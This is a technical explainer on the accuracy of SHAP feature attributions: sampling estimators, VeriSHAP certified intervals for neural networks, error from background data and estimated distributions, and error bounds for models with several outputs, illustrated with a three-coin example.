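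This rule samples each contribution separately, which takes two evaluations. The sum no longer telescopes, so efficiency holds only on average. In the coin model, the lowest score rises by about 1.28 per evaluation under the greedy rule and 1.33 with complete orderings, so the rule doesn't help there. It is more useful when a few of many features cause most of the noise. The program must also estimate the variances. If a feature contributes in only 1% of orderings, there is an 82% chance that its first 20 samples are all zero. Its estimated variance is then zero and its score infinite, so the program stops sampling it unless it sets a minimum variance.

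*Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) estimates the contributions of participants who train a shared model without pooling their data. It groups them into clusters and satisfies the null-player axiom exactly, symmetry only within each cluster, and efficiency approximately. With 16 participants, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.985 with the exact Shapley values. Rank correlation measures only the ordering of participants, but a payment scheme also needs accurate amounts.

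Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *From Points to Coalitions*, divide a dataset into nested clusters, sample orderings of the clusters at each level, and pass each cluster's credit down to its parts. They state that all four axioms hold approximately and bound the efficiency error by the sum of the sampling errors at each level. That bound is looser than necessary, because the contributions along each sampled ordering telescope. With the recommended 256 orderings, their bound on an individual cluster's error gives no guarantee at all that the error stays within 0.1, even if cluster values range only from −1 to 1.

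Passing credit down from a cluster to its parts also breaks additivity, even if the program reuses its orderings, because each part receives credit in proportion to its value on its own. Suppose a cluster earns 4 in each of two games, and its two parts are worth 1 and 1 alone in the first game and 3 and 1 in the second. The parts receive 2 and 2 in the first game and 3 and 1 in the second, for totals of 5 and 3. In the combined game, the parts are worth 4 and 2 alone, so the cluster's credit of 8 splits into 5.33 and 2.67.

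## Certified intervals and the errors they leave out

Most of the error bounds so far leave some doubt about any single explanation. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of orderings to sample, but the resulting error bound holds only with a chosen probability. At 95%, up to one run in twenty may contain an attribution outside the stated error, and the user cannot tell which. Other bounds depend on unobservable quantities, such as γ, the game's distance from additivity, in the Leverage SHAP bound of Musco and Witter, or ε₂ in the EmSHAP bound of Lu and colleagues.

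A certified interval is a pair of computed bounds guaranteed to contain the exact SHAP value for one input. The guarantee applies only to the game used in the computation, so the interval does not account for errors in the game itself.

### Bounding whole groups of coalitions

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSHAP, an algorithm that computes certified intervals for the SHAP values of neural networks. It uses methods from neural network verification, a field that tries to prove statements such as "no small change to this image alters its label".

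VeriSHAP sorts the coalitions into branches. Each branch has a list of included features and a list of excluded features, and it contains every coalition that has all of the former and none of the latter. To explain feature i, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. Put all coalitions without feature i into one branch.
2. For each branch, find a lower and an upper limit on the marginal contribution of feature i that hold for every coalition in it.
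3. Multiply the limits by the branch's total Shapley weight and add them up over the branches. The two sums are limits on φ_i.
4. Split a branch by choosing another feature, including it in one half and excluding it from the other. Return to step 2.

In the coin model, feature 1 contributes 4 to coalitions without feature 2 and 10 to coalitions with it, so the first interval is [4, 10]. Splitting on feature 2 produces two branches of weight 1/2 with a constant contribution in each, so both ends of the interval become 10/2 + 4/2 = 7, the exact value. Splitting on feature 3 instead would have left the interval at [4, 10].

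Step 3 does not require listing the coalitions. If a branch includes r features and excludes s − r, its weight is

r! (s − r)! / (s + 1)!

This is the share of orderings in which feature i joins after all the included features and before all the excluded ones. The undecided features don't affect it.

The limits in step 2 come from bound propagation. The program represents a coalition by n numbers, 1 for a known feature and 0 for a missing one, and lets each undecided feature take any value from 0 to 1. Then, layer by layer, it computes a range for each unit in the network that contains every value the unit can take. If a and b lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes 2a − 3b lies between −3 and 2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, then narrows the range to between 0 and 2. These ranges can be too wide because they ignore how units depend on one another. For example, a − a comes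 out between −1 and 1. Linear bound propagation carries linear formulas through the network instead of ranges, so a − a comes out as 0. For a linear model, it gives the exact SHAP value before any split. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, so a branch needs no further splitting once all its coalitions fall within one region.

In practice, VeriSHAP bounds v(S) instead of the marginal contributions, so that one set of branches serves all features. A branch that includes feature i counts towards the average value with the feature, a branch that excludes it counts towards the average without it, and an undecided branch counts towards both. For the coins, with the tightest possible limits on v(S), the intervals develop as follows:

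| Splits so far | Branches | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | [−12, 12] | [−12, 12] | [−12, 12] |
| On feature 1 | 2 | [2, 12] | [−5, 5] | [−5, 5] |
| Then on feature 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The intervals start wider, but four branches are enough to compute all three values exactly, because the program never has to split on the irrelevant coin.

The algorithm splits up to 4,096 branches at a time, starting with those that have the largest product of weight and width. In the worst case, it ends up with one branch per coalition, as expected from the hardness results. But the user can stop at any point and keep a valid interval.

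### How far VeriSHAP reaches

Boetius and colleagues trained small networks on tabular datasets and explained ten test inputs for each, with 100 background rows and a ten-minute limit. They compared VeriSHAP with the SHAP library's exact explainer, which evaluates every coalition. The table gives median times in seconds. "Within 10%" means that the half-width of every interval is at most 10% of the network's output.

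| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | VeriSHAP within 10% | VeriSHAP within 1% | VeriSHAP exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | out of memory | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | 23 | out of memory | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | 25 | out of memory | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | 27 | out of memory | 37 | 322 | not reached |
| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | 49 | 322 | not reached |
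| Annealing | 38 | out of memory | 269 | not reached | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | 13 | not reached | not reached |

VeriSHAP's advantage on exact values may be largely due to the memory limit on enumeration. Enumeration took 9 seconds at 20 features. If that time doubled with each added feature, a program that processed the coalitions in small batches would take about 36 seconds at 22 features and five minutes at 25. Those times are close to VeriSHAP's, although the comparison is rough because the networks differ in size. The advantage on intervals is much clearer. Enumerating the 10^18 coalitions of 60 features is infeasible, while VeriSHAP got within 10% in 13 seconds.

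An interval of ±10% is wide for 60 features, though. If the attributions add up to roughly the size of the output, they average 1.7% of it, so the interval cannot show whether a typical attribution is positive or negative. In a separate 400-second run on one input, the half-width for Sonar fell to 1.13%.

VeriSHAP failed to reach tight intervals on three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, so the number of features does not determine where it stops working. The width of the first interval is a better guide. Across the tabular networks, this width predicted how many branches the program would need to get within 10%, with a correlation of 0.956 on logarithmic scales, so a user can recognise a hopeless case early.

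The type of network also affects the computation time. On Mushroom, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network, 199 seconds for one with residual connections and 670 seconds for one with tanh units, which are curved everywhere. For networks with one hidden layer and up to about 790,000 parameters, the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters. These networks are far smaller than a language model with thousands of input tokens.

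VeriSHAP can nevertheless be exact in some much larger games. Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a handwritten 2 into 64 squares, replaced missing squares with zeros, and explained the network's score for the digit 4. VeriSHAP found all the exact values in 34 seconds, after 512 rounds. At up to 4,096 splits per round, it needed at most about two million splits, roughly what complete enumeration of 21 features would need. So few were probably enough because much of the image is already black. Replacing a black square with zeros changes nothing, so the square is a null player and needs no split. Using an average image as the baseline would remove this shortcut.

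### Testing estimators on neural networks

Most tests of estimators on many features, including Musco and Witter's, have used exact values from tree models. VeriSHAP provides exact values for neural networks with up to 25 features. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP on these networks too. The corrected tree surrogate of Witter and colleagues did best in their benchmark, but its performance varied widely across these networks.

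For Steel, which had no exact values, Boetius and colleagues measured the distance from each estimate to the nearer end of the certified interval and called it an optimistic error. That description is correct only for estimates outside the interval. For example, an estimate of 7 for feature 1 of the coins is exact, but by this measure it would have an error of 3 against the interval [4, 10].

Each estimator was given as many samples as the graphics processor's memory allowed, but none matched VeriSHAP's accuracy on the Mushroom, Default and Auto datasets. A single run of an estimator was much faster than VeriSHAP but gave no indication of its error, so each run was repeated 100 times. The repeats took KernelSHAP 346, 123 and 351 seconds on the three datasets, compared with 25, 133 and 316 seconds for VeriSHAP's exact values. A hundred repeats is generous for estimating a variance, and ten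 would have taken a tenth of the time.

### Certificates for product games

Where v(S) is a product with one factor per feature, a certificate takes far less computation. QuadraSHAP's integral is exact with at least n/2 evaluation points. For a smaller number m, Mohammadi and colleagues prove an error bound that a program can calculate in advance. If feature j contributes the factor u_j when known and 1 when missing, then

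|error in φ_i| ≤ |u_i − 1| × Π_i × B(m, Λ_i)

Here Π_i is the product of max(1, |u_j|) over the other features, and Λ_i is the sum of |1 − u_j| / max(1, |u_j|) over the same features. The function B is the smallest value, over all ρ > 1, of

(32/15) × exp( Λ(ρ + 1/ρ − 2)/4 ) / [ ρ^(2m) (1 − ρ^−2) ]

Suppose 100 features each have the factor 0.99. Then Π is 1, Λ is 0.99 and every SHAP value is about −0.0063. With two points, the error is certified to be below about 10^-5, and with three points, below 3 × 10^-8. The exact rule needs 50 points. The bound works well when most factors are close to 1. The program uses the exact rule if no smaller number of points meets the user's tolerance.

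In tests with 1,000 features, the median certified number of points was 4 for a kernel model and 43 for the odds of a logistic regression, compared with 500 for the exact rule. No input needed more than 14 points to reach an error of 10^-6, so the certificate is conservative, but not excessively.

The certificate assumes exact arithmetic. On the survival model with 396,065 features, the largest difference from the full rule was 1.75 × 10^-7 at requested tolerances of both 0.1 and 10^-6. Because this difference didn't change with the tolerance, it is probably rounding error, which Mohammadi and colleagues have not yet bounded.

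*An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) criticises an earlier QuadraSHAP bound because it contained an unspecified maximum of a polynomial over an ellipse in the complex plane. The formula above replaces that maximum with quantities computed from the factors. The anchor scheme itself covers products whose factors lie between 0 and 1. Its example is a network of devices, where device j is active with probability p_j and v(S) is the probability that at least one device in S is active. The SHAP values are then linked by

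φ_i = φ_1 + (p_i − p_1) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of the product, over all j other than 1 and i, of (1 − p_j t) dt

With two devices and probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, φ_1 is 0.15 and the integral is 1, so φ_2 = 0.15 + (0.5 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.45. The scheme computes one value exactly and the rest from closed-form estimates of such integrals, each with a computable error bound. For 100 devices, it took 18,000 arithmetic operations, with a certified error below 2.1 × 10^-6. Permutation sampling with 100,000 orderings took 40 million operations and had an error of 7.9 × 10^-4.

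Both certificates extend to sums of products but not to a general neural network, whose output has no such form.

### A finite background sample

The values in the VeriSHAP table are exact for a game built from 100 background rows, and a different 100 rows would give a different game. In the coin model, the attributions of feature 1 against the four possible references are 0, 0, 20 and 8, with a standard deviation of 8.2. The exact value for a random sample of 100 rows therefore has a standard error of 0.82, even though the certified interval for that sample could have zero width.

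*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that SHAP values and rankings for deep learning models became more stable with larger background datasets. It recommends using as many rows as possible, even the whole training set, although computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

Choosing the rows carefully can also reduce how many are needed. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) uses kernel thinning to pick a small set of rows whose distribution closely matches the full data. In the paper's tests, this often matched the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third as many rows.

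They also state that the error in v(S) is at most the model's largest absolute output times a distance between the two samples. They define this distance as the square root of the integrated squared difference between the smoothed densities. The bound fails in general. For example, if one density is uniform from 0 to 100 and the other from 100 to 200, apart from slight smoothing, the distance is only 0.14. For a model that outputs 1 on the first interval and −1 on the second, the bound is therefore 0.14, but the averages differ by 2. Multiplying the bound by the square root of the volume of the feature space, here √200, corrects it, but with many features this factor can make the bound too large to be useful.

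### An estimated conditional distribution

With the conditional value function, the program must also estimate how the missing features depend on the known ones. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) splits the resulting error into observation bias, caused by too little data, and structural bias, caused by wrong assumptions about the distribution.

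Observation bias arises when few data points share the explained input's exact feature values, such as a height of 5.879 feet. In one example, the model 10x2 ignores feature 1, but feature 1 still receives 5 of the 10 points of attribution because the explained input is the only one of 100 rows with its value of x1.

The example of structural bias uses two features that record the same quantity in different units, so that x1 is always 2x2. The models 10x1 + x2 and x1 + 19x2 therefore always give the same output. At the input (2, 1), both return 21, but a program that assumes independence gives attributions of 20 and 1 for the first model and 2 and 19 for the second. The conditional values are 10.5 and 10.5 for both. The difference between the program's attributions and the conditional values is an error only if the user wants conditional values, since 20 and 1 are the exact marginal values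 for the first model.

More data reduces observation bias but not structural bias, while simplifying assumptions often reduce observation bias but increase structural bias. Neither bias has a certified limit, because the true conditional distribution is unknown. Recent statistical methods provide confidence intervals for averages over many predictions, but they don't certify individual explanations. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) proposes intervals for a conditional measure of a feature's overall importance and reports finding no earlier method with valid large-sample intervals for such a measure. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) covers the marginal version. It trains an estimator of SHAP values with a loss that small errors in the fitted model barely affect, and it bounds the average squared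 error by the estimator's excess loss plus a penalty for those errors.

### A data distribution known only within limits

An analyst may know only that each feature's distribution lies within some range. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, compute the resulting range of SHAP values, which they call a SHAP interval. They assume independent features, each with two possible values, and a model that outputs 0 or 1.

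Their method relies on the SHAP value being a polynomial in the features' probabilities and linear in each one separately. Its largest and smallest values over a box of possible probabilities are therefore always at corners of the box. The same argument works for the coin model. Let a_j be the average of coin j, which is 0 for a fair coin. At the input (1,1,1), the SHAP values are

φ_1 = (1 − a_1)(7 + 3a_2) and φ_2 = (1 − a_2)(5 + 3a_1)

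If each coin lands on +1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, each average lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The SHAP values at the corners of this range give intervals of [5.12, 9.12] for feature 1 and [3.52, 6.72] for feature 2. At the corner a_1 = 0.2 and a_2 = −0.2, the values are 5.12 and 6.72, so the ranking of the two features depends on the exact probabilities. About 100 tosses per coin would leave this much uncertainty.

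A box for n features has 2^n corners. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a SHAP value can exceed a given threshold within the box is NP-complete even for decision trees, whose SHAP values are easy to compute for any one distribution.

They tested the method on a decision tree for California house prices with eight binary features, which gives 256 corners. They estimated each probability from five samples of the data and set its range to one standard deviation on either side of the median. With samples of 6.4% of the data, the top three features could change for 4 of 20 houses. With 12.8%, the complete ranking could still change for 10 of them. Overlapping intervals do not necessarily mean that a ranking can change. For one house, the interval for housing age overlapped those of three other features, yet age ranked above all three at every corner. The intervals are guaranteed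 to hold only if the box contains the true probabilities, and a margin of one standard deviation does not ensure that.

The model's predictions can be uncertain as well. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) studies how much SHAP values could change if a few more training examples of unknown class were added without changing the tree's splits. For example, a leaf with 8 positive examples out of 10 predicts 0.8, but two more examples could move its prediction as low as 8/12 or as high as 10/12.

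### Adding the errors up

By the triangle inequality, the distance between a reported attribution and the one the user wants is at most the sum of the steps between them:

total error ≤ h + b + s

- h is the error within the game: half the width of a certified interval if the program reports its midpoint, or a sampling bound.
- b is the error from building the game with limited data. If every v(S) is off by at most ε, then b is at most 2ε, as Biccari and colleagues proved.
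- s is the largest change in the SHAP value if the population of interest differs from the one that supplied the data.

In the coin example, a certified exact value from 100 background rows has h = 0. At 95% confidence, b is about 1.6, or two standard errors. If the user's coins may land on +1 with any probability between 0.4 and 0.6, s is 2.12, so h + b + s is about 3.7 on an attribution of 7. The s term should cover only differences between populations, because b already accounts for the sampling of the rows.

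Suppose VeriSHAP has narrowed every interval to ±0.01 for a model with 25 features that outputs a probability. Each row's attributions lie between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives b = 0.37 for 100 background rows at 95% confidence. The total is 0.38, and computing the exact values would reduce it only to 0.37. Reducing b to 0.01 would take about 138,000 rows, and VeriSHAP has to bound the network's output separately for each one. b is typically much smaller than this worst case, and the spread of the attributions across rows gives a better estimate of it.

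The total is only as reliable as its least reliable term, so if h is certified and b holds with 95% confidence, the total holds with 95% confidence. If the conditional distribution is estimated, ε is unknown, and the user cannot calculate the total, however narrow the certified interval is.

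## Models with several outputs and their error bounds

Many models return a list of numbers instead of one. An image classifier may score 1,000 kinds of object, and a language model may score 50,000 possible next tokens. If the language model's input has 100 features, explaining all its outputs takes five million SHAP values, one for each feature and output pair.

In a vector-valued game, each v(S) is a list of q numbers, one per output. To turn the coin model into such a game, keep the original formula as output A and add an output B:

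- A = 4x1 + 2x2 + 6x1x2
- B = 2x1 + 8x2x3

At the input (1,1,1), the prediction is the list (12, 10). The coalitions have these values:

| Coalition | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 4 | 2 |
| {2} | 2 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 12 | 2 |
| {1,3} | 4 | 2 |
| {2,3} | 2 | 8 |
| {1,2,3} | 12 | 10 |

Practitioners usually compute SHAP values for each output separately, which gives 7, 5 and 0 for A and 2, 4 and 4 for B. Biccari and colleagues asked whether the axioms require this or whether a fair rule could let the outputs influence each other's attributions.

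### The axioms separate the outputs

The axioms carry over to lists of outputs, but some become weaker. A null player must now leave every output unchanged for every coalition it joins. Coin 3 never affects A, but it affects B, so it is not a null player in the vector-valued game. A rule can therefore satisfy the null-player axiom and still give coin 3 some credit for A.

Biccari and colleagues prove a rigidity theorem, which states that any rule satisfying efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and linearity must compute the ordinary Shapley value of each output separately.

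The proof splits the game into a sum of simple games. Each simple game assigns a list c, with one number per output, to every coalition that contains all members of some group T, and a list of zeros to all other coalitions. Features outside T are null players, so they receive zeros. The members of T are interchangeable, so they receive identical lists. By efficiency these lists add up to c, so each member gets c divided by the size of T. If c is zero for some output, every feature's share is zero for that output too.

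| Simple game | Pays (A, B) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains 1 | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Contains 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Contains 1 and 2 | (6, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Contains 2 and 3 | (0, 8) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Sum | (12, 10) | (7, 2) | (5, 4) | (0, 4) |

Every vector-valued game is a sum of games like these, so additivity completes the proof. Biccari and colleagues first split the game by output and use full linearity. Neither is needed when working with whole lists, as above.

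The theorem is thus a short extension of Shapley's own argument. Its practical consequence is that any rule that mixes outputs must violate at least one axiom. Each axiom can be the one that fails, as these four rules show for the coins:

| Axiom violated | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Give each feature the average of its two SHAP values for both outputs | Both totals are 11 instead of 12 and 10 |
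| Null player | Add to each attribution for B the feature's SHAP value for A minus an equal share of A's total | B becomes 5, 5, 0; a fourth coin that neither output used would get −3 |
| Symmetry | Add to each attribution for B the feature's contribution to A in the order 1, 2, 3, minus its SHAP value for A | B becomes −1, 7, 4 |
| Additivity | Divide each output's total in proportion to the features' absolute SHAP values, summed over both outputs | A becomes 4.9, 4.9, 2.2 |

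Biccari and colleagues state that the result depends on imposing the axioms directly on lists. They note that other rules would be possible if one instead required efficiency only for a weighted total of the outputs, or introduced preferences between outputs.

A joint summary of several outputs often doesn't need a new rule. Because Shapley values are linear, the SHAP values of a weighted sum of outputs are the same weighted sum of the outputs' SHAP values. For example, the SHAP values for A's score minus B's at this input are 7 − 2, 5 − 4 and 0 − 4, or 5, 1 and −4, which add up to the difference of 2. This does not work for nonlinear summaries, such as the probability that a classifier computes from all its scores, because they define a different game.

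### One network or three

Biccari and colleagues also ran an experiment on data from 15,931 people. The data had 75 blood measurements and clinical variables before the researchers removed highly correlated ones. They trained one neural network to predict age, sex and MetSCORE, a measure of metabolic risk, and three separate networks that each predicted one of these. They explained all four networks with DeepExplainer, an approximation in the SHAP software that passes the differences between an input and reference inputs back through the network's layers. They used 100 reference inputs.

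| | Age | MetSCORE | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, joint network | R² = 0.621 | R² = 0.812 | 94.9% correct |
| Accuracy, separate network | R² = 0.653 | R² = 0.817 | 95.0% correct |
| Cosine similarity of feature importance | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| Rank correlation of feature importance | 0.946 | 0.900 | 0.864 |

The joint network trained in 89 seconds, compared with 249 seconds for the three separate networks. It was slightly less accurate, mostly on age, and ranked the features in a similar order.

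This experiment measures agreement between models, not the accuracy of the attributions. DeepExplainer produced both sets of values, so an error it makes on both networks would not show up. The comparison also used the overall importance of each feature, which can match even when the attributions for individual patients differ. If importance means the average absolute SHAP value, as in the paper's plots, all the numbers are positive, which tends to make cosine similarities high.

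Biccari and colleagues explain the agreement with a stability bound. If two models' predictions never differ by more than ε on the data distribution, their SHAP values differ by at most 2ε for every feature and output. But Biccari and colleagues do not report the largest difference between the networks' predictions. Both networks' age predictions were off by about six years on average, so the networks may well disagree by three years on some people. The bound would then allow attributions to differ by up to six years, so it would not explain why they match closely.

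The bound also assumes the conditional value function, which averages only over inputs that occur. The marginal value function can evaluate a model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as the women who lift well in the moving company example. Two models that agree on all the data may differ by any amount on those combinations.

### The open problem

The fifth open problem listed at the end of the paper is to find "reduced-order, sampling-based, or variational approximations" of the SHAP values of multi-output models that keep all the axioms and are feasible to compute for large models. Biccari and colleagues regard Morales's truncated expansion as a partial answer, but they consider its extension to several outputs, with rigorous error bounds, still open.

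The rigidity theorem shows that the target is a list of ordinary SHAP values, so any method for one output can be applied to each output in turn and keeps its axioms. The remaining question is how the computation and the error grow with the number of outputs q. One run of a model usually returns all its outputs, so a single evaluation of v(S) can serve all of them. Most of the bounds below are not stated in the papers on SHAP values, but they follow in a few steps from published proofs or standard inequalities.

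### Sampling orderings once for every output

Permutation sampling works the same way with several outputs, except that each marginal contribution is a list with one number per output. For the ordering 2, 3, 1, feature 2 adds (2, 0), feature 3 adds (0, 8) and feature 1 adds (10, 2). These lists add up to (12, 10), as they do for any ordering, so efficiency holds for both outputs on every run. Feature 3 adds 0 to output A in every ordering, even though it affects output B.

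With q outputs there are nq estimates instead of n, so Hoeffding's inequality requires

M ≥ (R²/2ε²) × ln(2nq/δ)

orderings. The number of outputs appears only inside the logarithm. For 100 features, contributions within a range of R = 1, and ε = δ = 0.05:

| Outputs | Orderings | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,659 | 165,900 |
| 10 | 2,120 | 212,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,041 | 304,100 |
| 50,000 | 3,823 | 382,300 |

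Explaining 50,000 outputs with the same sampled orderings takes 2.3 times as many evaluations as explaining one. Sampling new orderings for each output would take more than eight billion evaluations.

Sharing the orderings correlates the errors of different outputs' estimates without changing the accuracy of any single estimate. In the coin model, feature 2 contributes 2 or 8 to output A and 0 or 8 to output B, with variances of 9 and 16. Both contributions tend to be large when feature 2 joins late, so their covariance is 4. The variance of the difference between the contributions is 9 + 16 − 8 = 17 per ordering, compared with 25 for separate orderings. For the sum, sharing raises the variance from 25 to 33. Shared orderings are therefore better for explaining why a model prefers one class to another, provided that the contributions to the two outputs are positively correlated.

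### Bounding the whole error list

The bound above limits the error of each output separately. For a model with many outputs, one may instead want to limit the Euclidean length of a feature's errors, which is the square root of the sum of their squares across outputs. This also limits the error of any weighted sum of outputs. For example, if the length is at most 0.05, the error in the difference between two outputs is at most 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07.

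A direct way to get there is to make each of the q errors smaller than ε/√q, but this multiplies the number of orderings by q. A better way is to treat each sampled list as one random object. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2024), in *Empirical Bernstein in smooth Banach spaces*, present inequalities by Pinelis that do this for averages of random vectors, and the number of dimensions does not appear in them. Suppose that a feature's contribution list is never further than B from its mean, and that its total variance, added up over the outputs, is σ². Applied to M sampled orderings, Pinelis's version of Bernstein's inequality says that the average is off by ε or more with probability at most

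2 exp( −Mε² / (2σ² + 2εB/3) )

Applying this to n features requires

M ≥ (2/ε²) × (σ² + εB/3) × ln(2n/δ)

If a classifier outputs probabilities, any two of its lists of probabilities are at most √2 apart, so a contribution list has length at most √2. It follows that σ² is at most 2 and B is at most 2√2. For 100 features and ε = δ = 0.05, about 13,600 orderings are enough, whether the classifier has ten classes or 50,000. Splitting the error target among 50,000 outputs would require about 765 million orderings.

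The error bound can still depend on the number of outputs, q, through σ² and B. It is independent of q only when the lengths of the contribution lists do not depend on q either. Raw scores, unlike probabilities, have no fixed total, so these lengths can grow with q. If each of 50,000 scores can change by 1 when a feature is added, a contribution list can have a Euclidean length of √50,000, or about 224.

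The variance in this formula is usually unknown, and 2 is a pessimistic value for it. With σ² = 0.02, about 450 orderings would be enough. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas give an inequality that uses the sample variance instead of the true one. As the sample grows, the leading term of their inequality matches that of the inequality with the true variance, including the constants. A second version stays valid if the program checks the error after each ordering and stops when the error is small enough.

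For SHAP values, this gives an error bound that a user can compute from the sampled orderings and a known limit on the outputs. The bound can also cover the error from a finite background sample. If each ordering uses a fresh reference input from the population, the sampled lists are still independent and their mean is the marginal SHAP value. The interval then includes both the sampling error and the background error, which it would leave out if every ordering used the same fixed set of 100 background rows. This method requires as many background rows as orderings.

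### One regression for all outputs

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP can also use the same set of coalitions for every output. The regression matrix depends only on the sampled coalitions, so the program factorises it once and then solves for each output.

The same sample can give more accurate estimates for one output than for another. If the program evaluates only {1} and {2,3}, output A again gets the inexact estimates 7, 2.5 and 2.5, while output B gets its exact values, 2, 4 and 4.

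Musco and Witter state their guarantee for Leverage SHAP for a single output, but their proof covers several with almost no change. It has two steps. The first shows that the sampled coalitions determine all the coefficients in a stable way, which has nothing to do with the values of the game. The second shows that the gaps between the game and the closest additive game nearly average out. Their lemma for this step already allows a matrix with any number of columns, although their theorem uses only one. Putting each output's gaps in a column gives, with probability 1 − δ,

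sum over outputs of ‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ εn × (sum over outputs of the smallest weighted sum of squared gaps)

with the same order of evaluations as before, n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ). For the coins, the smallest sums are 6 for A and 10.7 for B, so the total squared error is at most 3 × 16.7 × ε, or 50ε.

This guarantee covers the total, so an output with small values may have a large error relative to its own size. Rescaling the outputs does not help, because it changes the guarantee but not the estimates. The original guarantee holds for all q outputs at once if each is allowed a failure probability of δ/q. The first term then barely grows, but the second is proportional to 1/δ, so it grows by a factor of q. With 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second term rises from 20,000 to 20 million for 1,000 outputs, not counting the unspecified constant.

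The KernelSHAP bound of Chen and colleagues extends in the same way. Its largest noise factor depends only on how the program samples coalitions, so it does not change. The other term, which contains the weighted squared gaps, becomes a sum over outputs.

The error bound for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP has a much better dependence on δ. Li and colleagues bound the error of all n attributions as one vector, using an inequality that applies equally to an n × q table of attributions. Under their sampling probabilities, each sampled coalition S contributes the output vector v(S) multiplied by a weight vector whose Euclidean norm is the same for every coalition. The proof therefore works for several outputs if one replaces the limit on |v(S)| with a limit on the Euclidean norm of v(S).

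For a classifier's probabilities, subtracting 1/q from each of the q outputs keeps the length of the output vector below 1. With 100 features, an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 5%, the bound requires about 4.8 million evaluations. A single probability requires 1.2 million, because its values can be kept between −1/2 and 1/2. Four times as many evaluations are therefore enough for 50,000 times as many attributions. The 0.05 now limits the length of the whole table of errors.

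This result does not cover ordinary KernelSHAP or Leverage SHAP, whose estimates are slightly biased in finite samples. Li and colleagues point out that biased estimators often perform better in practice, but that most proofs for them treat the bias as an extra error term, which gives worse bounds.

### Truncated expansions

A truncated expansion has the same form for several outputs, except that the coefficient c_k of each term is now a list. Morales proves the bound W_i(x) × ‖r‖ for one output, where r is the dropped part of the model. For several outputs, let ‖r‖² be the sum of their mean squared dropped parts. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument then works with the lengths of the lists in place of absolute values:

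length of the error list for feature i ≤ W_i(x) × ‖r‖

If the outputs share one set of terms, W_i(x) is the same as before, and the average over inputs carries over. If the program keeps all terms up to order D, the root-mean-square length of the error list is at most ‖r‖/(D + 1).

In the coin model with D = 1, the program drops 6x1x2 from A and 8x2x3 from B, so ‖r‖ = √(36 + 64) = 10. The error lists for features 1, 2 and 3 are (3, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 4), with lengths 3, 5 and 4. The bound on the average is 10/2 = 5, which feature 2 reaches. The bound for a single input is 0.78 × 10 = 7.8.

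The extension that Biccari and colleagues ask for therefore exists, and its constant does not get worse with more outputs. But the constant still grows exponentially with the number of features.

A program can choose one list of terms for all outputs or a separate list for each. With a shared list, it computes each term only once, but the outputs must share a limited number of places. If the program could keep only one interaction for the coin model, a shared list would include x2x3 and leave out output A's interaction. With separate lists, it could keep one interaction for each output.

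### Computation that the outputs share

Many neural networks compute their outputs by multiplying the last hidden layer by a matrix. Since Shapley values are linear, multiplying the hidden units' attributions by the same matrix gives the outputs' attributions. A language model with 4,000 hidden units and 50,000 token scores therefore needs only 4,000 attributions per feature, which determine the attributions of every token score exactly. This reduces storage and the number of surrogates to fit. It does not work for token probabilities, which are a nonlinear function of the scores.

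Something similar happens with linear models whose features follow a multivariate normal distribution. Biccari and colleagues show that the conditional SHAP values of feature i for all outputs are

φ_i = Bᵀ M_i (x − μ)

where B holds the weights of the features for each output, μ the features' averages, and M_i is a matrix that depends only on the correlations and variances of the features. Computing M_i exactly takes a sum over all coalitions. But the outputs and the input do not enter into it, so one good approximation of M_i serves every output, every input and every linear model on the same data.

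For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.5 and the input (1, 1), an output with weights 10 and 0 has SHAP values of 7.5 and 2.5, and an output with weights 0 and 4 has SHAP values of 1 and 3. In both cases the feature with zero weight has a nonzero SHAP value, as is usual with the conditional value function. Both results were computed from the same two matrices.

### Surrogates and the constant 2

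The 2ε bound of Biccari and colleagues applies to any surrogate, where ε is the surrogate's largest error on any output for any coalition. The constant 2 cannot be smaller in general, because if the surrogate is too high by ε for every coalition with feature 1 and too low by ε for every coalition without it, the attribution of feature 1 is off by exactly 2ε.

They also prove a sharper bound, which replaces 2ε with the largest error in a marginal contribution. If a surrogate is too high by 5 on every coalition, its marginal contributions are exact, so the sharper bound is correctly 0, while the other is 10.

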